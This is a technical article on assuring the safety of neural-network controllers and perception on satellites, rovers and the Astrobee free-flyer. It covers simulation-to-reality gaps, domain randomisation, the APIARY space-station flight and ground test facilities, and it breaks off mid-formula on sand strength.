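# Safety assurance for learning-based autonomy on satellites and planetary robots

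## Why space robots cannot be fully tested before they are used

Safety assurance is the branch of engineering that gathers evidence, in a form outsiders can check, that a machine will not do unacceptable harm in its intended job. On spacecraft and planetary robots, engineers have begun to replace some hand-written software with learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in a simulator. Most of the evidence about such a component comes from trying it out, but nobody can build its target environment, meaning the place and conditions in which it will work, on Earth.

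The machines covered here are satellites, landers, rovers and free-flyers, which are small robots that float inside or near a space station. Learned components can do several jobs on them. Pose estimation works out from camera images where another spacecraft is and which way it faces. Terrain classification sorts the ground into types such as bedrock, boulders and sand. Steering turns measurements into commands for wheels, fans or thrusters, and planning picks a route or an order of tasks.

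Learned systems have already done some of this work on real missions. In December 2025, a generative AI model classified terrain and planned the route for two drives of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. According to *Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model identified boulder fields and sand ripples in images from orbit and plotted a path with waypoints through them. The model ran on Earth, and engineers sent the result to the rover. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to turn InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) did the same with Astrobee, a cube-shaped free-flyer about 30 centimetres across on the International Space Station. Learned landing on the Moon or Mars exists only in the simulation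 studies that they cite.

### Why the machines have to act alone

Distance is the most obvious reason. Anthropic, whose model planned the Perseverance drives, reports on its page *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* that a signal takes about twenty minutes to reach a Mars rover. The delay varies with the positions of the planets, but it is always far too long for a person to steer the rover with a joystick.

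Satellites near Earth have almost no signal delay, but they spend most of their time out of sight of a ground station. Djebko and colleagues could communicate with InnoCube for at most about 12 minutes per pass, which was too short to finish one of the tests they had planned.

Some events also happen too fast for operators on Earth to intervene. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) reports that while NASA's Curiosity rover drives, its software compares tilt and other readings with set limits eight times a second and stops the drive if one is out of bounds. The software makes about 9,600 of these checks in the twenty minutes that a signal takes to arrive.

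None of this requires machine learning. Curiosity's limit checks are ordinary software, and so was the Remote Agent, a planning and fault-diagnosis program that ran NASA's Deep Space One probe for stretches of 18 and 6 hours in the late 1990s. The case for learned components is separate and depends on the task. For steering, Djebko and colleagues argue that classical controllers take a long time to design and perform poorly when the model of the spacecraft contains errors. The case is stronger for perception. Alwyn Goodloe of NASA's Langley Research Center concedes in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* that no effective conventional method exists for it.

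### What Earth cannot reproduce

A robot in orbit is in free fall, so it can move along three axes and rotate about all three. On Earth, something has to hold it up, which restricts its motion. NASA's Ames Research Center tests Astrobee on a cushion of air above a large granite table, where the robot can only slide in two directions and rotate about the vertical axis. The network that Stewart and colleagues trained outputs three forces and three torques. The table allows motion from only two of the forces and one of the torques, so the other three outputs first moved a real robot on the space station.

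A rover weighs more in tests on Earth than it will on Mars, where gravity is 38 percent of Earth's. *Using physics-based simulation towards eliminating empiricism in extraterrestrial terramechanics applications* (2024) lists three usual ways to correct for this: a rig that carries part of the rover's weight, a lighter rover, or artificial soils made for driving tests. In one case, engineers stripped a 907-kilogram rover to 340 kilograms, 37 percent of its original mass, so that its wheels pressed on the ground about as hard as the full rover's would on Mars.

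A weight-relieving rig reduces the load on a test rover's wheels, but Earth's full gravity still acts on the grains of sand beneath them, as *General scaling relations for locomotion in granular media* (2016) points out. In simulations, Dan Negrut's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that sand is stiffer and more supportive on Earth than on the Moon or Mars, according to the university's *Robotic space rovers keep getting stuck. UW engineers have figured out why*. A lightened test rover therefore meets firmer ground than the flight rover will, so the test overstates the flight rover's mobility.

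Radiation and sunlight in space are also hard to reproduce in ground tests. Charged particles can wear out a chip or flip a stored bit, and a flipped bit in a neural network's stored numbers can change its behaviour even when the program has no errors. Where there is no air to scatter sunlight, shadows are nearly black and lit metal can blind a camera, so the same object can look very different an hour later.

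Laboratories can reproduce several of these conditions separately, with a particle beam for a processor, a strong lamp for a camera or a granite table for a free-flyer, but they cannot subject a whole robot to all of them at once. Hobbs and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it is impossible to completely replicate space conditions on the ground, citing radiation, gravity and dust.

Some robots will also have to work on terrain that nobody has seen close up. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) gives the example of a proposed lander for Europa, an icy moon of Jupiter. No camera has ever been on Europa's surface, so physicists cannot describe it at the scale of a lander's leg. Martian gravity is a different problem, because physicists know its strength very well but have nowhere on Earth to reproduce it.

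Engineers can simulate only the conditions they have thought of. If they are unsure of a value, they can vary it during training so that the controller tolerates the error, a technique called domain randomisation. Djebko and colleagues, for example, varied InnoCube's moments of inertia (its resistance to being turned) by 15 percent either way on each axis.

Uncertainty about Europa's surface is epistemic, which *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella, 2023) defines as the kind that more data can reduce. But those data would have to be collected on Europa. Even near Earth, data have been scarce. SpaceNews (2019) reported that makers of self-driving cars had spent more than a decade collecting recordings from thousands of vehicles, while spacecraft builders had nothing comparable.

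Unknowns can also arise inside the robot. The software of Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the space station, had passed formal verification, a mathematical check. But in orbit a fault appeared in the robot's joint sensors, and the software could not tell the faulty readings from real high torque. *A Review of Verification and Validation for Space Autonomous Systems* (Cardoso, Kourtis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the control system froze and waited for instructions from Houston. Freezing was safe in that case, but it would not be safe for a lander 50 metres above the ground.

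### What training produces

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. Small units called neurons stand in layers, and each one multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a fixed curve:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The result becomes the input to the next layer. Training changes the weights $w$ and offsets $b$ until the final output scores well on some measure. The Astrobee network is tiny by current standards, with two inner layers of 64 neurons, because it had to fit into less than a megabyte on the robot's control board. If every neuron in the first inner layer connects to every neuron in the second, those connections alone have 4,096 weights.

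Engineers trained the InnoCube and Astrobee networks by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The network tries an action, the simulator computes the result, and a formula called the reward gives that result a score. Training then adjusts the network's weights to make higher-scoring actions more likely. For Astrobee, the reward increased as the robot neared its goal position and orientation, and decreased with the square of its speed.

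The reward only approximates what the designers want, and they cannot tell from a high score which rule the program has learned. Ellis and colleagues give the example of a program that learned to reach green squares in a grid. The goal square was always green in training, so the program seemed to have learned to reach the goal.

Learning by trial and error takes thousands to millions of runs, so it happens in a simulator. The difference between how the system behaves in the simulator and in the target environment is called the simulation-to-reality gap. Djebko and colleagues note that this gap is a particular problem for neural networks, because they do well within the range of their training examples but tend to fail outside it. An input unlike anything in training and testing is called out-of-distribution.

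After training, the weights usually stay fixed. Goodloe describes reinforcement learning as learning that continues during operation. It can be used that way, but the InnoCube and Astrobee controllers were trained on the ground. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) treat training aboard the spacecraft as a matter for the future in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*. A fixed network normally gives the same output every time for the same input, but engineers cannot predict which inputs it will receive or what it will output for an input they have not tested.

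### Where the usual software checks stop working

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, while validation checks that it does what the mission needs in its real setting. A rover can pass verification and fail validation if, for instance, it obeys every speed limit in the specification but still digs itself into soft sand.

Conventional verification requires engineers to write down what the software should do. Goodloe, whose examples come from civil aviation, gives the standard form. A program is correct if, whenever it starts with a condition $\psi$ true, it ends with a requirement $\varphi$ true. Engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement, and testers measure how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most critical aircraft software, the tests must use every entry and exit point in the code, produce every outcome of every decision, and make every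 condition inside a decision both true and false.

A neural network passes these checks easily, but passing shows very little. The code is a loop of multiplications with hardly any branches, so a few tests cover it. The network's behaviour is determined by its 4,096 weights, none of which can be matched to a requirement. Researchers have tried counting how many neurons the tests activate instead, but Goodloe judges high counts easy to achieve and not very meaningful.

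A deeper problem is that the specification $\varphi$ is often missing. Goodloe asks how one would specify a hummingbird for a program that sorts pictures of birds, and the same question applies to a sand ripple on Mars. Engineers have only labelled images. They can hold some back to measure accuracy, but Ellis and colleagues warn that the resulting score can inspire too much confidence, because it is reliable only if future data resemble past data. That condition fails when a mission is deliberately sent to new terrain.

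Steering is easier to specify than perception. In a flight test that Hobbs and colleagues describe in 2026, a network pointed a satellite's sensor at a target while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. That requirement is a good $\varphi$, and a computer can check it at every moment. The break with ordinary practice is therefore only partial, and its severity depends on the job. Goodloe concludes that builders of safety-critical systems should stick to functions for which such specifications exist. This advice is sound but very restrictive, since it rules out much of perception, where learned components have the least competition from other methods.

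Spacecraft test teams often feed the software recorded data and check that the code runs correctly on the flight hardware. This suits learned components badly because a recording does not react to what the software does. If a controller turns the satellite slightly too far, the next reading in the recording does not reflect the mistake. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it observes next, so a small error can grow as it would in flight. Hobbs and colleagues want closed-loop tests at every stage for this reason. *Verification and Validation for AI-Enabled Autonomy*, a poster by two NASA interns, adds that evidence about a trained model does not automatically extend to the whole machine around it.

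### The trust gap

Learned autonomy is rarely tested in space. In their 2026 paper, Hobbs and colleagues attribute this to a "trust gap", in which mission operators don't trust the technology enough to allow much testing because it has been tested so little. Money is part of the reason, as is the damage a mistake can do, because a collision in orbit makes debris that can cause more collisions. In their 2022 paper, Hobbs and colleagues say that this discourages anyone from launching a prototype just to test it.

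An earlier European project, HOPAS, aimed to have a learned controller adjust the steering of the OPS-SAT satellite in orbit. Djebko and colleagues report that full closed-loop control by the network was tested only in simulation and on the ground. Stewart and colleagues trained three Astrobee controllers but flew only one, and they regret that there was no time on the station to test their other simulation results.

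Some teams have still tested autonomy in space, usually by choosing tests where a failure would do little harm. NASA first uploaded AEGIS, a program that picks rocks for a rover to photograph, to its Opportunity rover after the rover had worked on Mars for almost six years. The first orbital tests of neural controllers mostly involved turning a satellite, which Hobbs and colleagues consider easier to train and safer to test than moving it from place to place. The gap between testing and use is therefore narrow for a small satellite with a backup controller and very wide for a Europa lander, which would get one attempt. Success on the small satellite is not enough to show that the lander will work, because it is evidence about a different component in a different environment.

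Engineers who cannot get one decisive test have to build their argument from partial ones, each covering something the others miss:

```
Simulation
    train the component and test it in software
        ↓
Physical test facilities
    recreate one or two space conditions with real hardware
        ↓
Statistics
    work out how much a run of successes can show
        ↓
Vision tests
    try learned perception on unfamiliar scenes
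        ↓
Mathematical verification
    prove a property for every input in a stated range
        ↓
Run-time assurance
    block or replace commands that would break a safety limit
        ↓
Watchdogs
    flag poor performance or conditions outside the tested range
        ↓
Plan checks
    examine a rover's drive before the rover makes it
        ↓
Staged release
    run on the flight processor, then in shadow mode
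    (live data, no power to act), then with limited control
        ↓
Safety case
    argue from all the evidence that the system is acceptably
    safe for one stated use in one stated environment
```

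## Training and testing in simulation

Engineers use simulation twice for a learned component: to train it by trial and error, and then to test what the training produced. A simulator is a program that computes how a machine's state changes after each command:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t; \xi)$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the state at one moment (position, speed and orientation), $a_t$ is the command, and $\xi$ stands for physical constants such as mass and friction. The function $f$ contains the physics the engineers chose to include. A simulator can therefore be wrong because a constant has the wrong value or because $f$ leaves out an effect. Engineers have a good method for coping with wrong constants, but missing effects are much harder.

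### Building and checking the model

A simulator's dimensions and masses come from design data, and most of its other values come from tests of single components. Marsal I Castan, Uchida and colleagues (2026) describe this work in *PINGU* for a 25-kilogram laboratory robot that floats on a film of air. They fired one thruster against a force plate and measured about 0.7 newtons. But the robot's eight thrusters share one air supply, so as more of them open, the pressure drops and each produces less thrust. A simulator that multiplied 0.7 newtons by the number of open valves would overstate the total thrust, and a controller trained in it would probably brake too late.

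The same robot has a reaction wheel, a spinning disk that turns the body the opposite way. Its model needs only two constants:

$$J\frac{d\Omega}{dt} = \tau - b\,\Omega$$

$\Omega$ is the wheel's speed, $\tau$ is the motor's torque, $J$ is the wheel's moment of inertia and $b$ is friction. Marsal I Castan and colleagues compared this model with the torque they measured across the wheel's speed range.

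A model of the whole vehicle needs the same check, but for a satellite the best data arrive only after launch. In the flight test that Hobbs and colleagues (2026) describe, the simulated orientation mostly stayed within 5 degrees of the real one, with the largest differences while the satellite settled after big turns. This is good evidence for the model of the satellite's motion, but the team did not predict the flight. They ran the simulations afterward, using the satellite's actual starting state, which nobody could have known precisely beforehand.

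### Why training uses cheaper models than testing

Training needs so many runs that each one must take little computing time. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught a four-legged robot to walk in 250 million simulation steps, shared among 8,192 copies of the robot simulated in parallel. This took about 11 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The simulated world was just an open, flat floor.

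The models used for training in satellite simulations are similarly simple. The US Air Force programme that Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* treated each satellite as a rigid body, with no sloshing fuel or bending solar panels, and used simplified, linear equations for its motion around another satellite. For rovers, the ground takes the most computation to simulate. Orsula, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Dust*, had a simulator that could fill a landscape with millions of separate grains, but this was too slow for large-scale training, so they did most of their training on hard ground that the wheels could not dent.

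Testing needs far fewer runs than training, so each run can take more computing time. It also needs a more detailed model, because the network may have come to depend on a simplification in the training model. Hobbs and colleagues trained their satellite controller on textbook equations and first searched for failures using those equations. They then used a more detailed model of the satellite they were going to fly, in the open-source spacecraft simulator Basilisk. A detailed model can include effects such as actuator saturation, where a motor reaches its limit and cannot deliver the commanded output.

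A second simulator is most useful when different people wrote it, because it is less likely to contain the same mistakes. If a network scores well in one simulator and badly in the other, at least one of them models something incorrectly that affects the network's performance. Good scores in both don't rule out a shared error, especially if both simulators use parameters from the same design file.

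Controllers then move to real hardware. Some work without retraining, as the InnoCube controller did for Djebko and colleagues. When a controller fails, engineers look for what the simulator left out, add it and train again. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this is acceptable for robots on Earth but that mistakes in space have much more serious consequences, so as many of these failures as possible have to happen on the ground. Some parts of a simulation are very hard to check against reality on the ground. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on a legged robot that walks and jumps, names low gravity as one of the main untested parts of its simulation.

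### Domain randomisation

Ordinary training looks for the network weights that earn the most reward in a single simulated world. Domain randomisation looks for weights that do well on average over many worlds with different constants:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\;\middle|\;\pi_\theta,\ \xi\right]\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $r$ is the reward at each step of a $T$-step trial. The inner average is the network's expected total reward in a world with constants $\xi$. The outer average covers all the worlds that the engineers allow, weighted by how often each occurs, $p(\xi)$. In practice, the simulator draws new constants for each training episode, as *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (2026) explains.

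Because the formula maximises an average, a network can score well and still fail badly in a rare combination of conditions, such as a heavy robot on a slippery floor. There is also little theory to rely on. According to *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), all known mathematical bounds on the simulation-to-reality gap under domain randomisation assume, at a minimum, a finite list of possible actions. These bounds therefore don't cover most robot controllers, which choose from a continuous range.

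Randomisation usually lowers performance somewhat during training. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone had to balance a pole while its mass, inertia and motor response varied by up to 10 percent. The network trained this way scored 398 in training, against 428 for a network trained with fixed values. In 1,000 trials with varied values, the network trained with randomisation scored 643 and the other scored 440. Both tests were simulations, so the result shows only that the network tolerated errors the engineers had anticipated.

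A controller trained on too narrow a range of simulated conditions is brittle. Naik and colleagues trained one walking network with friction fixed at 1.0 and another with friction between 0.6 and 1.0, then tested both on a real robot crossing a wet vinyl sheet. The robot fell in three of ten trials with the fixed-friction network and in none with the other. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because if the two networks had been equally steady, all three falls would still have happened to the fixed-friction network about one time in ten.

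If the range is too wide, the controller becomes cautious or weak because its commands must be tolerable across the whole range. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a humanoid robot. The error in its forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with the narrow range, 0.20 with the middle one and 0.27 with the widest. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) found the same pattern in a small drone and recommends varying mass, inertia and thrust by 10 to 20 percent. This is a sensible starting point for other machines, but the right range depends on how well engineers know each constant.

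Curriculum training makes a wide range of conditions easier to learn by starting with an easy version of the task and adding difficulty in stages. Naik and colleagues trained one network for 200 million steps on flat ground, then added slopes of up to 10, 15 and finally 20 degrees, with 50 million steps at each stage. They tested it in an indoor yard built to resemble the Moon's surface. When walking across the side of a slope, the robot fell in nine of ten trials with a network trained without randomisation. With the network trained on slopes, it either got across or stopped halfway and remained standing. Naik and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to stop because falling reduced its reward in training. On flat ground in the same yard, the robot did well even with the network trained without randomisation, so a test there alone would not have revealed the difference.

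Domain randomisation can only vary what the simulator contains. If $f$ has no term for an effect, no choice of $p(\xi)$ will expose the network to it. In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) trained docking controllers for a floating robot while varying its mass and applying a steady push and twist of random strength. On the real robot, controllers from all three training methods broke the limit on turning speed in 59 to 68 percent of time steps. Arora and colleagues attribute this to the thrusters, which are either fully on or fully off and switched only five times a second. Varying the mass or adding a steady push does not reproduce the resulting jerky motion. They also did not vary the sensor noise, and say the controllers' tolerance of poor position data is untested.

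### How much randomisation helped a real rover

Orsula and colleagues used a physical rover to measure the benefit of randomisation. They trained networks to make the small four-wheeled rover follow a moving target, then ran them without further training on a bed of basalt gravel that stood in for lunar soil. The table below gives the average position and heading errors for networks trained with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a predictive model of the world and uses it to train the network.

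| Training in simulation | Target at 5 cm/s | Target at 15 cm/s | Target at 25 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed terrain, no randomisation | 3.4 cm, 4.2° | 4.2 cm, 6.8° | 4.4 cm, 7.1° |
| Randomised physics, noise and delays | 2.5 cm, 1.6° | 3.3 cm, 2.3° | 4.1 cm, 2.9° |
| Same, with a different terrain for each copy | 2.3 cm, 1.7° | 3.3 cm, 1.9° | 3.6 cm, 2.3° |

Randomisation cut the heading error by more than half at every speed, while the position error fell less. Once the physics was randomised, the table shows a clear difference from varied terrain only at the highest speed. Orsula and colleagues put more weight on varied terrain. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), which introduces the simulator they used, makes a stronger claim than the table supports, calling a network trained on 512 terrains "far superior" to one trained on a single terrain.

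Making the physics more realistic with extra training on simulated grains helped even less. It reduced the position error from 2.3 to 2.2 centimetres at the lowest speed, left it at 3.3 centimetres at the middle speed, and required much more computing. The learning algorithm mattered more than any of this. With the same varied training, a network trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a very common method, was off by 13 to 15 centimetres.

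These networks drove well on loose gravel, although they had been trained on hard ground. Leaving an effect out of training therefore does not always make a controller fail. The controller received a new measurement of its error 25 times a second, so it could correct for a slipping wheel much as it would for a delayed command, which its training had included. This probably works only for mild slipping, because a wheel that is digging itself into sand needs a different response, which the training could not have taught.

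The experiment was also easier than a mission in one respect, because motion-capture cameras gave the rover its exact position. Only one network from each kind of training drove the real rover, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance in training.

### APIARY, from simulator to Space Station

In its APIARY experiment, the US Naval Research Laboratory took a network through the whole process and into orbit. Stewart and colleagues describe the training of the Astrobee controller. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes the flight.

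The network replaced only the part of Astrobee's software that works out forces and torques. Its inputs were the robot's velocity, its rate of turn and its distance from the goal in position and orientation. The team trained it with PPO, which limits how far each update can change the network's behaviour. In outline, the reward was:

$$r = k_p\left(1-\tanh\frac{e_p}{0.1\text{ m}}\right) + k_o\left(1-\tanh\frac{e_o}{20^\circ}\right) - k_v\left(\lVert v\rVert^2+\lVert\omega\rVert^2\right)$$

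The errors in position and orientation are $e_p$ and $e_o$, the velocity and rate of turn are $v$ and $\omega$, and each $k$ is a weight. The 0.1 metres and 20 degrees are the tolerances within which Astrobee's own software counts a movement as complete. The position term is 24 percent of its maximum at 0.1 metres from the goal, but less than 0.01 percent at half a metre. A network that starts far from its goal therefore gets almost no sign that it is moving the right way.

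The training ran in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab simulator with 10,000 copies of the robot. The curriculum had 22 levels, and a copy moved up a level after keeping its reward above a set threshold for 1,000 time steps, or 16 seconds. Stewart and colleagues varied the robot's mass because they did not know whether it would carry a payload on the station. The largest turns in this table are approximate conversions from the numbers they used to encode orientation.

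| Levels | Variation in goal position, per axis | Largest turn | Variation in mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none (9.09 kg) |
| 2–3 | none | 10°, then 20° | none |
| 4 | ±0.1 m | 20° | none |
| 5–9 | ±0.1 m, rising to ±0.4 m | 20°, rising to 70° | ±0.5 kg |
| 10–20 | ±0.5 m, rising to ±1.5 m | 80° | ±0.5 kg |
| 21–22 | ±1.5 m | 80° | ±1.0 kg, then ±1.5 kg |

The team trained two other networks for comparison. One trained without a curriculum, on random goals up to a metre away from the start. The other followed the same curriculum, but the mass varied by up to 9.09 kilograms either way, from almost nothing to double the real mass.

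All three networks then attempted random goals in Isaac Lab, with 10,000 simulated robots and ten random seeds. With the normal mass, the network that later flew reached the goal within tolerance in 92.0 percent of runs. The network trained without a curriculum did so in only 9.8 percent, even though Stewart and colleagues had matched the goals to its training. The network trained with the widest range of masses did best, at 95.4 percent, so a very wide range did no visible harm here. When the mass in the test varied by up to 9.09 kilograms, the flown network still succeeded in 89.2 percent of runs.

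The second simulator was NASA's own, which is built on Gazebo and runs the same control software as the real robot. It was only partly independent of the first, because the team had exported its Isaac Lab model of Astrobee, including the mass, from the Gazebo simulator. Any error in those figures would have been present in both. When the network controlled undocking in the simulated station, the robot slightly overshot the goal, drifted sideways and turned noticeably off its heading. These errors were smaller with NASA's standard controller.

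The network then moved a real Astrobee 0.3 metres on the granite table at Ames. The robot drifted and turned much as it had in simulation but stayed within tolerance. It also undocked successfully with and without its arm attached.

On 27 May 2025 the network controlled an Astrobee robot on the Space Station for about seven minutes and eight manoeuvres. In the undocking move, the robot stopped short of the 0.5-metre target but within the 0.1-metre tolerance. In the simulated station it had gone slightly too far, so the simulation seems to have mispredicted even the direction of the error. The flight also included two 20-degree turns. The tolerance for these was also 20 degrees, so a robot that barely turned would have passed, and the results are very weak evidence of the network's accuracy.

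The first docking attempt failed. The robot's software detected that the position error had exceeded its limit and switched automatically to the standard controller, which held the robot still. Chapin and colleagues could not establish the cause but suspect that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong. An operator started a second attempt, which succeeded. Chapin and colleagues acknowledge that the network was less accurate than the standard controller, although they compared the network's flight with a simulation of that controller rather than with a second flight.

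Stewart and colleagues believe that the simulation results of the two networks they did not fly would also have carried over to the station. This is plausible for the network trained on the widest range of masses, which had the same design as the flown network and scored better in simulation. But the flight tested only one network on one robot. Another network might depend on a different flaw in the simulator, and a lead of three percentage points in simulation is small compared with an error whose direction the simulation apparently got wrong. The flight also did not test how well any network performs when the mass changes, which was the purpose of the wider range. The network trained without a curriculum missed its goal about nine times out of ten in simulation, so a matching result on the station would have meant failing about as often there.

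Astrobee could fly a network that failed 8 percent of its simulated runs because the conditions were forgiving. The small robot moves through a cabin on electric fans, the tolerances were loose, and a trusted controller was ready to take over. If each of the eight manoeuvres had carried an independent 8 percent chance of failure, the odds of at least one failure would have been about even. When the docking failed, the robot held its position and tried again. For a lander on its final descent, the same simulated failure rate would be a reason not to fly the network.

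## Physical test facilities on Earth

A physical test exposes a system to friction, delays and loose connectors even if nobody anticipated them, but it also exposes the system to Earth's gravity and air. Engineers have built several kinds of facility that cancel or imitate one or two conditions at a time, and each kind supports a different claim about how the system will behave in flight.

### Air bearings, pools and free fall

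An air bearing holds a load on a thin film of pressurised air, so the load moves with almost no friction. A ball-shaped air bearing lets a platform turn about all three axes. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) describe such platforms as popular for testing how a satellite controls its orientation. Engineers can mount reaction wheels on the platform, or coils that turn a satellite by interacting with Earth's magnetic field. A cage of larger coils around the platform simulates the magnetic field in orbit.

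The platform has to balance almost perfectly on the ball. If a 10-kilogram platform has its centre of mass 0.1 millimetres to one side, gravity exerts a torque of about 0.01 newton metres, which is more than many small satellites' reaction wheels can produce. Tests on a badly balanced platform mainly measure how well the controller counteracts gravity.

Flat granite tables, like the one used for Astrobee, have a similar weakness. A tilt of 0.01 degrees makes a floating robot slide 8 or 9 centimetres in ten seconds, nearly all of Astrobee's 10-centimetre tolerance. Tables are most useful for studying contact, though they provide evidence only about motion in the plane of the table. Two satellites that touch in orbit can push each other away because no friction holds them in place. Hobbs and colleagues recommend low-friction surfaces for finding flaws in capture mechanisms and their control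 software.

In a neutral buoyancy pool, engineers add floats and weights to a robot until it neither rises nor sinks, which lets it move and turn in every direction. But water slows a moving robot, whereas in orbit it would keep going, so a controller that brakes too late can still pass a pool test. Gravity also still acts inside the robot, so fuel settles to the bottom of its tank. Pool tests are good for checking whether an arm can reach a handle or whether the steps of a repair work in the planned order, but they are poor evidence about a thruster controller.

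Real free fall is available on Earth, but only briefly. An object dropped from height $h$ falls for

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{g}}$$

A 100-metre drop tower gives about 4.5 seconds of weightlessness, and a tower four times as tall would only double that. An aircraft flying a parabola gives about 20 seconds, and can also fly arcs that produce lunar or Martian gravity. APIARY's manoeuvres on the space station lasted nearly a minute each on average, too long for a parabola. Drop towers and parabolic flights are better suited to short events, such as a gripper closing on a loose object.

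### Drones and robot arms that act out an orbit

Robot arms and drones can imitate much longer manoeuvres because a computer calculates the satellite's path and the machine only follows it. The path has to fit into a room, so engineers shrink distances by a factor $S_x$ and usually speed up time by a factor $S_t$:

$$x_{\text{orbit}} = S_x\,x_{\text{lab}}, \qquad t_{\text{orbit}} = S_t\,t_{\text{lab}}, \qquad v_{\text{orbit}} = \frac{S_x}{S_t}\,v_{\text{lab}}$$

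Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which 1 metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in orbit, and a minute represents an hour. At that scale, a drone that strays 1 centimetre from its path represents a satellite 10 metres out of place. A speed error of 1 centimetre per second represents an error of about 17 centimetres per second in orbit, and a delay of a tenth of a second represents six seconds.

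Hobbs and colleagues consider this magnified error useful because it shows whether a controller can work with very noisy data. The errors are also more natural than the random numbers engineers add in simulation, since they come from real air currents, motors and cameras. But the distance an error represents depends on the size of the room. In a room twice as wide, the scale could be 500 to 1, and the same 1-centimetre error would represent only 5 metres.

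Real navigation errors also follow a different pattern. A camera's estimate of the distance to another satellite usually improves as it gets closer, while the scaled laboratory error can still be 10 metres when the satellites are 20 metres apart. Sunlight can blind a camera in orbit for minutes, which does not happen to the motion-capture cameras that track a drone indoors. A controller that passes the laboratory test therefore tolerates errors of the laboratory's size and pattern, but a failure may be due to an error that no spacecraft would have.

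Some of these machines can carry the real sensor, which avoids part of the problem. The Aerospace Corporation put two mock satellites on robot arms in California and moved them along simulated orbits to test whether a sensor could track printed markers. The lighting still has to be right, which requires a specially built laboratory. Hobbs and colleagues tested their own satellite-pointing network with the flight computer and control board, then sent it straight to orbit. They skipped the arms and drones mainly because the network did not interpret images.

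*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) describes drone tests of satellite inspection for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In the simulated task, a 12-kilogram satellite flew around another satellite to view 99 points on its surface. The team trained 20 networks by reinforcement learning and chose four. A drone reproduced the inspecting satellite's path inside a cage while motion-capture cameras tracked the drone. Some runs used run-time assurance, a filter that changed the satellite's commands to limit its speed and keep it at least 10 metres from the target's centre. A separate filter on the drone kept it away from the walls.

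The team flew six open-loop runs, in which the controller received only the simulated satellite's position. Distances were 65 to 300 times smaller than in orbit, and time ran 10 to 20 times faster. Operators could see what the controller would do, but not how it handles disturbances, because it received no data on the drone's real motion. The team then repeated three runs in closed loop, feeding the drone's measured position back to the controller. All three used a distance scale of 65, so 1 metre in orbit was about 1.5 centimetres in the cage.

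| Controller | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Viewed almost all points within 350 seconds | Thrust commands fluctuated rapidly; the path drifted towards a wall and the drone's own filter stepped in |
| Conventional controller deliberately aimed at the target, with run-time assurance | Simulated satellite stayed 10 metres away; the drone strayed inside the limit | Both went inside the limit, then settled close to it |
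| Network with run-time assurance | Filter often reduced speed; the satellite missed some points | Similar to the network alone, including the drift towards a wall |

Dunlap and colleagues blame the rapid changes in thrust on noisy position data. The network's faster command rate is a less likely cause. It calculated five commands per second of orbital time, compared with one every ten seconds in training, but the open-loop run used the same fast rate and was much smoother.

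One suggested way to avoid the wall is to shrink the path further, which would keep the drone nearer the middle of the cage but also magnify the noise. At a scale of 130, each centimetre of error would represent 1.3 metres instead of 65 centimetres.

Two closed-loop runs with a network, both from the same starting point and both interrupted near a wall, are too little evidence for Dunlap and colleagues' conclusion that the network and the filter are robust to real disturbances, with minor improvements needed to the filter. The model also left out the satellite's orientation and assumed that it always faced its target. In these runs, this network did keep circling the target when its position data were noisy. The breach of the 10-metre limit is the more useful result, because it showed that noisy data could cause a filter that had worked with perfect data in simulation to let the satellite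 get too close.

### Why a lightened rover still misleads

Rover yards and desert sites are good places to test whether a rover can find its way around natural rocks, recover from faults and keep working through a long drive. A rig that carries part of the rover's weight imitates low gravity reasonably well on bare rock, which barely changes shape under the wheels, but not on sand, because the strength of sand also depends on gravity.

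Sand gives way when the sideways stress on it exceeds

$$\tau_{\max} = c + p\tan\varphi$$

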